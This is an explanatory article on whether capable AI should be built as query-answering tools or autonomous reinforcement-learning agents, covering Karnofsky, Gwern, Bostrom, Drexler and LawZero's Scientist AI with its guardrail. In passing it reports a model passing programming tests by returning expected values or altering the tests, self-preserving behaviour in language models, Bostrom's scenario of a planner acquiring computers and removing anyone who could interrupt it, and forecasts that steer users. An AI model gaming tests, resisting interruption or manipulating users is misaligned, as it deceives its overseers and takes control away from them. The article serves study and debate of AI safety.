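# Query-answering AI systems and autonomous reinforcement-learning agents: the trade-offs in capability and economic value

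## What separates a system that answers from one that acts

A *query-answering system*, also called "tool AI" or an "oracle" in the literature, is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose only output is an answer that a person reads and may act on. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one.

Some researchers propose that developers of very capable AI should build only query-answering systems, since a system that takes no actions has fewer ways to do harm. Their opponents expect agents to outcompete such systems, because agents can work without waiting for people, gather their own data and improve through practice. They think these advantages would make agents more intelligent as well as more useful. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount is about what the word "agent" covers.

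The argument in its present form goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. In May 2011 he raised the idea with one of the institute's supporters, the programmer Jaan Tallinn, in a call and a series of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He published the argument a year later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). *Tool AI*, an index entry on LessWrong, the forum that carried the post, credits him with the term "tool AI" and lists a reply a month later from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed both oracles and tools in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay by Gwern, argues the opposite case at length;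 it was online by August 2017 and cites work as late as 2022.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) revived the proposal in a more technical form, describing a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Its central component, the *Predictor*, gives probabilities for statements, and its training takes no account of the consequences of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) works out the mathematics of that training. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one part of a wider set of safeguards, in which the Predictor would forecast the likely consequences of possible actions.

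### Google Maps

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best-scoring one. The user can change a setting, look at another route or ignore the advice. He wrote to Tallinn that "Google Maps doesn't drive your car" unless somebody does the extra work of connecting the car to it.

He then boiled the difference down to one step of a program. Tool and agent both begin by working out, from an existing set of data D, which action A would give the highest value of some quantity P:

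A* = argmax over A of P(A, D)

For a route planner, A stands for a possible route, and P could be the negative of the expected journey time. The tool displays A*, along with its likely results and other high-scoring actions, while the agent executes A*. Programmers can build either one if they can separate the calculation from what the software does with the result, which Karnofsky thought was possible for nearly all software of the time. IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its operators could instead have had it list its top candidates with their scores.

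On this account, the intelligence lies in the calculation, so a tool gives up none of it. The account assumes that D stays fixed. If more data would help, the tool reports what to collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it, though Karnofsky allowed a small set of simple, pre-approved actions for fetching data. He also distinguished his tool, which had no goals of its own, from the oracle that the Singularity Institute usually discussed, an agent with its own goals that answered questions while confined and guarded. "Query-answering system" covers both designs because a user gets the same thing from either.

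Gwern disputes the example itself. People ask for directions in order to follow them, so the program's output changes the traffic it predicts. If it sends every driver down the same quiet street, that street becomes busy. In an extreme case, known as Braess's paradox, an extra road can lengthen everybody's journey because each driver takes the route that is quickest for them. Drivers' phones also report their positions back to Google, and drivers who dislike the results use the service less. Gwern assumes that Google constantly compares versions of the service on different groups of users and keeps the versions that raise usage. On that assumption, the service as a whole has something to maximise, a range of actions, random variation and feedback from the real world, and Gwern calls it a "secret agent".

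The fact that a system's answers have effects is only weak evidence that it is an agent. A weather forecast changes how many people carry umbrellas, but nobody considers the forecasting program an agent for that reason. Feedback is stronger evidence. If the results of past answers decide which version of a program survives, the service will drift towards answers that have certain effects, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. It is uncertain how far this describes Google Maps, because Gwern infers it from Google's general habits. Karnofsky had also granted that any behaviour can be described after the fact as maximising some quantity; he denied only that a single such quantity drives the program. The two descriptions can both be accurate, because Karnofsky was describing the routine that computes a route, while Gwern was describing that routine together with the company that tunes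 it and the drivers who follow it.

### How such systems learn

Most modern AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a program adjusts itself in response to data, and the kind of training matters a good deal to this dispute. In an invented example, a delivery firm sends a van across a river every morning, by bridge or tunnel, and has a log of past crossings.

*Supervised learning* is training on recorded examples that come with the right output. Each entry in the log gives the departure time, the crossing and the minutes it took. The system guesses the minutes, compares the guess with the record and adjusts itself to shrink the error. After enough entries, it can forecast that a crossing at eight o'clock will take, say, 20 minutes by the bridge and 24 by the tunnel. If the log contains only a few tunnel trips, all on unusually slow mornings, the tunnel forecast will be too high,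 and more training on the same log won't correct it.

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. The model learns to predict the next piece of recorded text. If the drivers had written their log in sentences, the model would learn that "bridge" follows "Left at eight, took the" nine times in ten. Pretraining resembles supervised learning, except that the text itself supplies the right output, so nobody has to label it. The model learns what drivers did and wrote down, which may not be the quickest way over the river.

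*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that earned more. For example, a system might choose whether a van takes a bridge or a tunnel, and the van follows its choice. The *state* is the situation when the system chooses, which here means the hour, the rain and the queue at the bridge. The *action* is taking the bridge or the tunnel. The *reward* is the negative of the journey time, so shorter trips earn more. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each state.

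Let the system start from the forecasts of 20 and 24 minutes. A policy that always followed the better forecast would choose the bridge every morning and find out nothing about the tunnel. So the system needs some *exploration*: on one morning in ten, perhaps, it takes the crossing that looks worse. On such a morning the tunnel takes 14 minutes. If the system moves its estimate halfway towards each new result, the estimate for the tunnel becomes

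24 + ½ × (14 − 24) = 19 minutes,

which beats the bridge, and the policy now favours the tunnel. The logs alone could not have brought this about. Exploration has a price, though, since on another day the experiment would have made the van late. The trip also showed only how long the tunnel took, and left open what the bridge would have taken that same morning. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*: feedback that scores only the option tried and does not reveal what the best option was.

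Most uses of RL involve longer chains of decisions. The choice of crossing may determine which side of the river the van is on for its next delivery. In that case, the policy has to maximize the total reward over the day, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, even if that means a slower first trip. If the only reward comes in the evening, the system must also work out which of the day's decisions led to it.

### Three properties that come apart

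Training by RL, the power to act on the world, and a system's control over its own computation and data are separate properties, but people often treat them as one in arguments about agents. Gwern's one-sentence summary of the essay groups them when it contrasts tools with "autonomous reinforcement-learning AIs" that act on their own and *meta-learn*, meaning that they improve the procedure by which they learn new tasks. Karnofsky's two-step definition covers the power to act and, through the fixed data set, control over data, but it does not specify how the system was trained.

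The properties do occur separately. A chess program may get all its strength from RL and still affect nothing beyond the board. Tallinn pointed out in 2011 that anyone could attach a trivial "master" program to a pure predictor. The master program would query the predictor for a message to send over the internet that would bring some goal closer, send it, and repeat. The combination acts, even though the predictor needs no RL and no goal. Engineers now routinely write programs of this general kind, called *scaffolds*, which use ordinary code to call a model repeatedly, give it tools and pass results back.

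A system can likewise control its data with hardly any power to act. In *active learning*, the system chooses which examples to have labelled or which experiments to run. An image classifier that selects the hundred photographs it classifies with the least confidence, for a person to label, influences its own training data but nothing else.

Four familiar kinds of system show how differently the properties can combine. The entries describe typical cases, and individual products vary.

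| System | Training by RL | Power to act on the world | Control over its own computation and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | None in the route search that Karnofsky describes; arguably some in a company's experiments on users | Displays a route, and the driver drives | Little: programmers fix the search, and traffic data arrive from phones |
| Chat model | Usually, after pretraining | Text for a reader | Some: it can reason at greater or lesser length before it answers |
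| Chat model with web search | Usually, sometimes including practice at searching | Text for a reader, and requests to websites | More: it chooses the queries, the pages and when to stop |
| Coding agent | Usually, often with a reward for code that passes tests | Edits files and runs programs, sometimes on systems in live use | A great deal: it chooses what to read, tries things out and responds to the errors |

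RL training barely distinguishes the last three rows. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that standard practice already extends pretraining with computationally heavy RL, tool use and scaffolds. A chat model trained with a great deal of RL may still only answer. A ban on action would therefore leave most current chat models unchanged. The Scientist AI proposal would change them, because its objections also cover training on the consequences of answers.

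Adding web search to a chat model gives it much more control over what it reads but only a little more power to act. If agents' advantage in intelligence comes mainly from choosing their own data and computation, a system that people would still call query-answering might gain much of that advantage. It could not do so if the advantage comes from acting on the world and being affected by the results.

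### A matter of degree

A coding agent can run with a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve or carry out a step before the process continues. If that person must approve every command, the agent works much like a query-answering system that suggests commands. Reducing approval to once an hour lets it act as an agent for that hour, without any change to the model. Karnofsky suggested that a tool could move along this scale gradually, gaining autonomy in data collection as its programmers removed the human review steps that had proved unnecessary.

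LawZero, the non-profit laboratory that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop the Scientist AI, defines agency as a matter of degree. Its paper *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) breaks agency into three components and calls a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all of them.

*Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred outcome. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing. An image classifier trained in the usual way for accuracy lacks it, but acquires a preference if its makers arbitrarily give one class double weight in training. *Intelligence*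 is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge through learning, memory and inference. LawZero wants a system with as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and very little goal-directedness, because it reasons that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the risk.

Affordances correspond closely to the power to act. Goal-directedness is broader than RL training, since a scaffold can also produce it. Fornasiere and colleagues add that even a model that has only been pretrained will often imitate goal-seeking behaviour in a suitable context, because the people who wrote its training text had goals. Control over computation and data fits their scheme less neatly, because the ability to search the web, for example, is both an affordance and a way to become better informed. If high intelligence requires a lot of such control, LawZero cannot limit affordances and increase intelligence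 as independently as it plans to.

Genewein and colleagues accept that high cognitive ability without agency is possible in theory, but they consider an oracle an agent if it interacts with a persistent world, where the effects of one answer remain when the next question arrives. Its actions are text, and it has less control over events and a narrower channel for influencing them than a robot or a coding agent has.

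Suppose the river-crossing system only publishes a forecast each morning, every driver in town reads it, and training rewards the system for accuracy over a whole month. Forecasts that send all the drivers onto the bridge every day could make traffic regular and therefore easier to forecast. Training would then favour those forecasts, even though nobody intended to fill the bridge. Genewein and colleagues warn that such a system would have the same incentive with its users, and might steer them into asking questions with predictable answers.

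LawZero's researchers call this problem *performative prediction*, meaning forecasts that change what they forecast. They propose scoring each forecast on its own, with no credit for making later ones easier. That removes the reward for herding drivers over a month, but it does not address a single forecast that comes true because people believed it. Fornasiere and colleagues propose a separate remedy for that case, which they say depends on solving a problem that is still open.

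## The case that agents will be more intelligent, efficient and valuable

Karnofsky held that a tool and an agent can run the same calculation, so leaving every action to people would not make an AI less intelligent. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that it would make an AI considerably less intelligent. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools economically because they replace the person who acts. He also expects them to be more intelligent, because the methods that learn to choose actions can also choose what to compute, which data to learn from and how to design the learner. He notes that the economic claim was already common. His claim about intelligence goes further, since it implies that a tool would be worse even at answering questions.

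### What people want from a machine

Gwern argues that advice is a substitute for the result people want, and that a product which delivers the result will sell better. People who ask for directions want to be at their destination, preferably without driving. People who search their photographs want a particular picture and don't care about the program's error rate on a standard test. Involving a person also slows the process, and once the software is fast, most of the delay comes from whoever has to approve its decisions. A machine that is worse than that person in many respects can then still be worth installing if it is faster or cheaper.

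He allows that regulation, unusual local circumstances and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. This makes the claim difficult to test, because a market in which tools prevail could mean that buyers don't much want agents, or only that something is limiting their adoption.

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to take the form of tools partly because he thought software generally does. In his reply of June 2012, Yudkowsky argued that this impression came from an unrepresentative sample, because people notice the programs that show them suggestions. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without asking for human approval. In Yudkowsky's view, getting human advice usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. His examples show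 that people readily hand over control, but they are all narrow programs that their makers could test on roughly the situations they would meet, and a general system with an open-ended job is much harder to trust.

In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, Bostrom argues that nobody could write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, and that some tasks would change before the programmers had finished. In his view, software that learns new tasks by itself, and discovers new tasks that need doing, would have a great advantage. This is mostly an argument for general systems, and much of it also applies to a general system that only answers queries.

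Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is more guarded. He thinks the best reason to expect agents is that they are useful. Running experiments or selling products means using a model of the world to pick actions that lead to the desired outcome, often in new situations with little room for trial and error. But he warns that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of what is going on that one might have expected driving to need.

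### Five levels of action

Gwern uses "action" very broadly. He sorts the choices open to a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, by how far they lie from the core of the computation:

1. **Within one computation.** A translation program can return to the words in a sentence that matter most for the next word of its output. Researchers call this *attention*.
2. **Within training.** A second program can decide how large an adjustment the network makes after each error.
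3. **In the selection of data.** A classifier that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat can ask for more cats.
4. **In the design of the network.** A search program can try out different numbers of layers and keep the arrangement that works best.
5. **In the outside world.** A robot arm can attempt a grip, register how it went and try a better one.

Gwern argues that choice helps at every level because most data are nearly worthless to a system that has already learned the basics. Such a system may learn more from one example from an unfamiliar region than from another thousand examples of a case it already predicts well. Recordings of experts contain few such unfamiliar examples, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so never show how to recover from them. Gwern observes that a tool trained on these recordings may be safe in the sense that it doesn't act, but still be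 dangerous because it fails outside routine use.

Long sequences make the problem worse. Suppose that a grip takes ten movements and the arm has ten options for each. There are then 10¹⁰ possible sequences, and if only a few succeed, a log of random movements will almost certainly contain no successful grip to learn from. An agent can build on its best attempt so far, but only if its attempts give it some sign of progress. Gwern concedes that an agent which explores at random does hardly better than a tool when rewards are very rare, and gives the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game on which simple exploration fails.

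He also cites a result from queueing theory that may support his opponents' case as much as his own. If each of *n* customers joins a queue at random, the expected longest delay grows in proportion to log *n* / log log *n*. If each customer looks at two queues and joins the better one, it grows only in proportion to log log *n*. Looking at three or more reduces the delay further by at most a constant factor. Nearly all of the gain comes from having any choice, so a system with a little discretion might capture most of the gain that a fully autonomous one would.

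Not everything on the list separates agents from query-answering systems. Gwern counts the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, as an example of attention, and a Transformer learns where to attend through ordinary training on recorded text. An engineer can likewise let a program search for a good network design and then deploy the finished network as a system that only answers queries. Levels 1 to 4 all concern control over computation and data, and only the robot arm needs power over the outside world. Gwern answers that a program and its environment are separated by a series of layers rather than a sharp boundary, and that a program can do more the more layers it controls. Someone who prefers tools can accept this and still choose not to give a program control beyond the fourth level.

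Gwern concedes that systems with choices at many levels are harder to build and can take far more computation to train. They may need less data or more, because some of the data goes into learning how to make the choices. He calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and defends it only as the least bad way to learn to control something complex. He claims that such systems perform better after enough training, and he thinks their lead probably widens as computers improve and tasks become harder.

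### An agent can always decline to act

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can match any tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate. Its possible policies therefore include everything a tool could do, and the best option in a larger set is never worse than the best option in a smaller one. If T is the set of policies open to a tool, A the set open to an agent, and V(π) the average result of following a policy π, then

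max V(π) over all π in A ≥ max V(π) over all π in T, because A contains T.

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 100 and a wrong one earns nothing. A system that answers immediately is right 60% of the time, so its average reward is 60. Looking something up first raises its accuracy to 90%, but each lookup subtracts 40 from the reward, so the average falls to 50.

Never looking: 0.6 × 100 = 60

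Always looking: 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50

An agent that has learned to look every time therefore earns less than a tool that cannot look. The proof still holds, because the agent could have chosen not to look. It covers the best policy available to the agent, which training may not find.

An agent that looks only when looking helps can do better than one that always looks or one that never does. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the system gets 95% of them right whether or not it looks. It gets 25% of the hard questions right without looking and 85% when it looks. The averages are still 60% without looking and 90% with looking.

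| Policy | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look | 95 | 25 | 60 |
| Always look | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| Look only when the question is hard | 95 | 45 | 70 |

Gwern's argument requires that the agent have enough data to learn where acting doesn't help, and a long enough future to recover what it loses by exploring where it does. Suppose a look costs only 10, but the agent needs 50 practice looks before it understands what it finds. It loses 500 on practice, then earns 20 more than the tool on every question, so it catches up after another 25 questions. The tool is the better purchase for a customer with 60 questions, and the agent is better for one with 10,000.

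The proof has two further limits. First, V has to include everything anyone cares about. If it leaves out the damage an agent might do, the proof shows only that the agent does at least as well on what remains. Second, the proof applies to extra options of every kind, so it gives no particular reason to favour power over the outside world. The action in the example is a search for information, which a query-answering system could also run if its builders allowed it. Gwern says a reader could accept the proof and still think the best agents and the best tools equally intelligent.

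### What a powerful tool would contain

Yudkowsky and Bostrom asked what a very capable tool would need inside it. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps does not check every route. On harder problems, a planner has to search cleverly, and it may first have to invent the search method. His example was Rubik's Cube, where it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that improved on this work would have to do original computer science research and write its own code.

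Yudkowsky was just as doubtful about Karnofsky's second step, in which the tool displays its result and people judge it. The reason for a chess computer's move may lie in billions of positions that nobody could read through. Rewarding the tool for accurate forecasts brings back the problem of performative prediction, since a forecast of certain death might come true because the patient despaired. Yudkowsky concluded that building a powerful tool would require much the same safety work as building an agent. He did not claim that the agent would be more intelligent, and he left open the possibility that a tool was the best design.

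Bostrom went further and imagined a programmer who specifies what counts as a solution and lets the software find one. If the search is sophisticated, the software may plan it, deciding which areas to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. One plan that scores well might begin by acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt the work. Bostrom thought it would be better in that case to build an agent deliberately, so that the programmers could see what criteria would determine its behaviour.

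His argument needs a step from searching to acting, which participants in an online reading group on the book questioned. In *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, one participant asked whether a search process and a goal are the same thing, and mentioned running general-purpose solvers without fearing that an agent would emerge. This objection is reasonable for present solvers, which search a space that a person has defined, but it is weaker for a system that can write and run its own programs.

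*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), offers more recent evidence that training for success produces unplanned initiative. Anthropic reported that its language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values or altering the tests, though nobody had asked it to do this. But the model was working as a coding agent and could already edit files, so this is weak evidence about systems that can only answer queries.

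Carlsmith describes how systems that are not agents could also combine to form one. In one example, one system proposes business plans, another forecasts their earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find the plans legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into jobs. The whole arrangement pursues the company's earnings, although no single part does. People could fill some of the positions as a check, but Carlsmith thinks it plausible that they would come under pressure to leave as the other parts became faster.

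In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues that a tool might recommend being turned into an agent. If you ask a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources you have, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing you own. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might not say so openly. It could have you copy the software into another design, or consult the tool so often that it effectively makes the decisions.

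A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and then stop would stop. Armstrong answered that it could suggest the plan first and stop afterwards. He admitted he had shown the effect only for a toy case, and that extending it to real systems would be a much longer project. The argument assumes that the planner counts its own software among the available means, which a route planner does not. A person also has to accept the plan, but would have a reason to, since the plan is a good one if the argument's assumptions hold.

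### Learning from experience

The newest argument for agents concerns the supply of data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) contend that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably cannot make it superhuman at many of the important ones. They believe that developers have used up most of the text that could still improve a strong system, or soon will, and that existing text by definition does not contain new theorems and scientific discoveries. Further progress would have to come from data that a system generates by acting, because such data improve as the system does.

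Proponents' main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then used reinforcement learning to generate a hundred million more by working with software that checks proofs. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this to the wider world. Future agents would have a continuous *stream* of experience lasting years, whereas most chat models carry little over from one conversation to the next. They would also learn from *grounded rewards*, which are measurements of what their actions caused. When an expert rates a system's advice before anyone has tried it, the system cannot learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. A health assistant could instead learn from its user's heart rate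 and sleep, and a scientific agent from the measured strength of a new material.

AlphaProof is weaker evidence for agents than it looks. It was trained with RL and produced its own data, but it acted only on a proof checker, and its output is a proof for people to read. By the definitions used here, it is close to a query-answering system. Even the health assistant might only give recommendations, but the Scientist AI proposal would still rule it out because the assistant's training depends on the consequences of its advice.

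Mathematics is also unusual in that a computer can check the result. Silver and Sutton argue that progress in other sciences has required contact with reality, and that a system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits. Genewein and colleagues similarly consider it highly improbable that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. Nobody has shown this by experiment, and neither argument shows that the AI must make the observations itself. A tool that proposed experiments for people to run would also have contact with reality, though more slowly.

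Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that systems may be harder to interpret if they move away from human ways of thinking. They add that physical experiments take time, which might naturally limit how fast AI could improve itself.

### Why restriction to tools might not last

Gwern's two claims lead him to predict that a world that restricts itself to tools would be in an unstable equilibrium, because anyone who switched to agents would gain an advantage. Others had predicted this on economic grounds. He thinks the equilibrium is even less stable, because users of agents would have better information as well as faster action.

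The logic resembles that of an arms race. In a hypothetical market, two firms that use tools each earn 50. If one switches to agents, it earns 70 and the other earns 30. If both switch, accidents reduce their profits and each earns 45. A firm earns more by switching whatever its rival does, so both switch and earn less than if they had kept using tools. An enforced charge of 25 for using agents would be enough to keep both firms using tools.

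*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes a similar view of human oversight, arguing that as AI output grows, people's capacity to check it becomes the scarce resource. Automating entry-level work makes it scarcer, because junior staff no longer gain the experience they need to check work competently. It becomes rational for each company to release unverified work, and the economy may end up with high measured output but little real benefit. This argument supports the prediction that agents will spread, but not Gwern's reason for it. If agents can spread while making most people worse off, their success in the market is poor evidence that they are better.

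*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the incentives behind the move to agents inexorable, which seems too strong. Genewein and colleagues also expect competition between states to favour whoever adopts powerful technology, but they think regulation and public reaction to accidents could slow AI development. They consider effective international coordination difficult and perhaps unrealistic. The prediction that tools will lose to agents therefore depends on nobody being able to enforce a restriction and on agents actually giving their users an advantage.

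In 2023 Ben West asked online readers how the forecasts of Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern had fared. One reader credited Karnofsky with anticipating something like the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern was winning, because companies were rushing to turn their models into agents. Another thought both sides were fairly wrong, because models had become far more general than supporters of tools would have predicted but were still "extremely non-agentic". That reader had expected such general ability to require agency, and still thought agents would probably come.

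The description of the models as non-agentic is now out of date, since some now work as coding agents. The reader's surprise is still evidence against the stronger versions of Gwern's claim about intelligence, because the models gained a great deal of general ability from predicting recorded text, before developers gave them much freedom to act.

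## The case for keeping prediction and action apart

People who want to keep prediction and action apart see no reason why intelligence should need built-in agency. They disagree about how to use a system without it. Some think the system only needs to answer questions, and that people should be the ones to act. Others want engineers to add any agency from outside the predictor, in program code that people can inspect.

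### Answers and bounded services

Karnofsky thought a tool could do the same thinking as an agent, and he expected a general-purpose tool to be "extraordinarily useful". In medicine, for example, much of the value of a new treatment lies in knowing what it is, so a hospital loses little if its doctors spend a week checking the answer. The argument is weaker for jobs made up of thousands of small decisions, such as running a warehouse, because each answer is worth very little and somebody still has to read it.

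Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, reached a related conclusion by another route in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that developers build AI systems to do particular tasks, and he expected this to continue as the systems became more capable. He used the term *service* for a system that performs a bounded task with bounded time and computing power, delivers a result and stops. A company developing a drug might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and another to predict side effects. General ability would come from having a service for nearly every task, including building new services.

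In Drexler's proposal, AI services would write most of the software, which gives him an answer to Bostrom's point that nobody could write special-purpose software for a whole economy. AI services could also speed up AI research without any single system improving itself in pursuit of a goal. But Drexler's services can take actions within their bounded jobs, so his proposal separates prediction from action less strictly than Karnofsky's. Its weak point is how the services are combined. Carlsmith's imagined company, in which four systems propose, forecast, vet and divide up business plans, consists entirely of bounded services and still pursues earnings. Managers who choose among the finished plans are using a set of tools, but if they hand that choice to another service, the company has built an agent. Drexler's proposal gives people many opportunities to intervene, though competition may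 still push them to stop doing so.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from computing power, and that developers use most of that power for prediction on static data, a fixed collection of text that doesn't change in response to the model. If he is right, a developer who never turns the model into an agent still gets most of its intelligence. Barak concedes that query-answering tools alone would not bring the same economic benefits as agents.

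His premise fits older models better than recent ones, because developers now spend far more on RL after pretraining. Compute is also only a rough guide to where a model's abilities come from, since a small amount of well-chosen training at the end can greatly change what it can do.

### Turning text into evidence

The Scientist AI is the most detailed design for a system that adds agency outside the predictor. In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 version, a world model generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. In the 2026 version, the Predictor estimates probabilities, and the *Explainer* suggests what the Predictor should take into account.

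The design begins with the training text, because models trained on it learn to imitate people who have goals. In an April 2026 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Bengio blamed this imitation for some of the self-preserving behaviour observed in language models. He added that RL then gives the models further goals that nobody chose.

LawZero's remedy is to label the text before training, which its researchers call *contextualization*. *The Case for Scientist AI* describes two labels. A *factual statement* records something such as a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven theorem. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a source said something at a certain time and place. For example, a web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes a record that its author made the claim, which is true even though the claim is false.

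Engineers would label whole databases at once, so nobody would have to judge individual sentences. Bengio explained that the verified facts matter less for their content than for the format they teach. Once the model has learned from mathematics and computer programs how to state that something is true, users can ask questions in that format about politics or psychology, where most of the evidence is what people have said. It is uncertain whether the format will carry over to those subjects. LawZero's researchers list this as an assumption and suggest tests, such as checking that the answers stay the same when someone rephrases or translates the question.

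### The Predictor and the Explainer

A user gives the Predictor a statement *y* and, if they like, some conditions *x* to take as given. It returns a number Q, which should come close to an ideal probability P:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

D is the full set of labelled records. P is the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach by starting with a preference for simple explanations and updating on all of D by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence. LawZero's researchers call an answer *honest* if it is produced only to estimate P. An honest answer can still be wrong, because the records may be incomplete or the computer may be too slow to get close to P.

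Suppose a drug company announces that its new pill lowers blood pressure, and the Predictor had given the claim a probability of 20% beforehand. The company would make the announcement with a probability of 90% if the pill worked, but also with a probability of 80% if it didn't. The announcement is therefore weak evidence:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22

A thousand websites that copy the announcement barely change the figure, because they would have copied it whether or not the pill works. An independent trial changes it a good deal. If the trial records a fall in blood pressure, and that result has an 80% probability when the pill works and a 10% probability when it doesn't, the probability of the claim rises to about 69%.

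A model that only imitates text might repeat a claim because it has seen that claim many times. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, objected that current models reject most conspiracy theories however often people repeat them. Bengio agreed about theories that the models recognise as conspiracy theories, but said the models still absorb the errors and prejudices that most people share.

The answers to most questions depend on things that nobody has observed, and the Explainer proposes what those things might be. If a user asks whether regulators will approve the pill by 2030, the Explainer might propose the statement "The pill lowers blood pressure". Say the Predictor gives approval a probability of 60% if that statement is true and 5% if it is false. The answer is then

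0.69 × 0.60 + 0.31 × 0.05 ≈ 0.43.

The full design averages over several sets of such statements, which users can read as an explanation of the answer. When the Explainer accounts for someone's claim, it must include the possibility that the claim is true. This forces the model to put a probability on the claim itself, even in subjects where the records contain only people's opinions.

Fornasiere and colleagues' design lets the Explainer propose misleading or self-serving arguments, because the Predictor checks each one. They compare this to proof systems in mathematics, where a limited but reliable checker can benefit from the advice of a powerful but unreliable source. However, checking should catch a false proposal more easily than a missing one. If the Explainer omits the fact that a trial had only twelve patients, the Predictor may never take it into account.

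### Training that ignores consequences

During training, LawZero's developers would compare the Predictor's probabilities with a fixed set of past records. The consequences of someone using an answer may not affect the comparison, a rule the developers call *consequence invariance*. The rule also covers the choice between versions of the model, so a developer could not release several and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best. Events after release can be added to the records for a later round of training, but only as evidence like any other.

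The rule still lets the Predictor forecast the consequences of actions, including the effects of publishing its own answers. Bengio compares the Predictor to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not the forecast leads people to act foolishly.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from LawZero, expresses the rule as a symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely given the past, swapping their labels should swap the Predictor's answers and change nothing else. In the paper's example, a counter starts at zero and moves up or down one step at a time. The published forecast determines the chance of each move, which stays between 25% and 75%. To steer the counter to +5, a system would have to push it upwards from both +3 and −3. The symmetry forbids this, because any upward push at +3 requires an equal downward push at −3.

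The symmetry doesn't prevent all steering. A system that always pushed the counter back towards zero would satisfy it, because zero is its own mirror image. The amount of protection in a realistic case depends on how many such symmetries it has, which the researchers leave as an open question.

The rule would also be hard for a business to follow. Gwern suspected that Google keeps whichever version of Google Maps raises usage. A firm that sold access to a Predictor would soon learn which version its customers preferred, and to follow the rule it would have to ignore that preference when choosing the next version.

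### The scaffold and its guardrail

The Predictor only returns numbers, and a scaffold acts on them. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a certain harm is if the user gets the answer and if the user gets no answer. The designers describe the harm in ordinary language. If the answer raises the risk by more than a set limit, the scaffold withholds it. LawZero's researchers call this check the *guardrail*.

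In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. The scaffold compares risks on a scale of log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If the risk without an answer were 1%, the increase would be

ln(0.30 / 0.70) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 3.7,

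which means that the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 42. A designer who tolerated an increase of 0.1, or roughly a tenth in the odds, would have the scaffold withhold it.

The scaffold also handles forecasts that come true because people believe them. Suppose voters trust the system so much that they elect whichever candidate it names. A forecast for either candidate would then be accurate, so the scaffold can't use accuracy to choose between them. LawZero's researchers want it to choose by a written rule that outsiders can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower estimated harm. Even with an auditable rule, whoever writes it might be choosing who wins the election.

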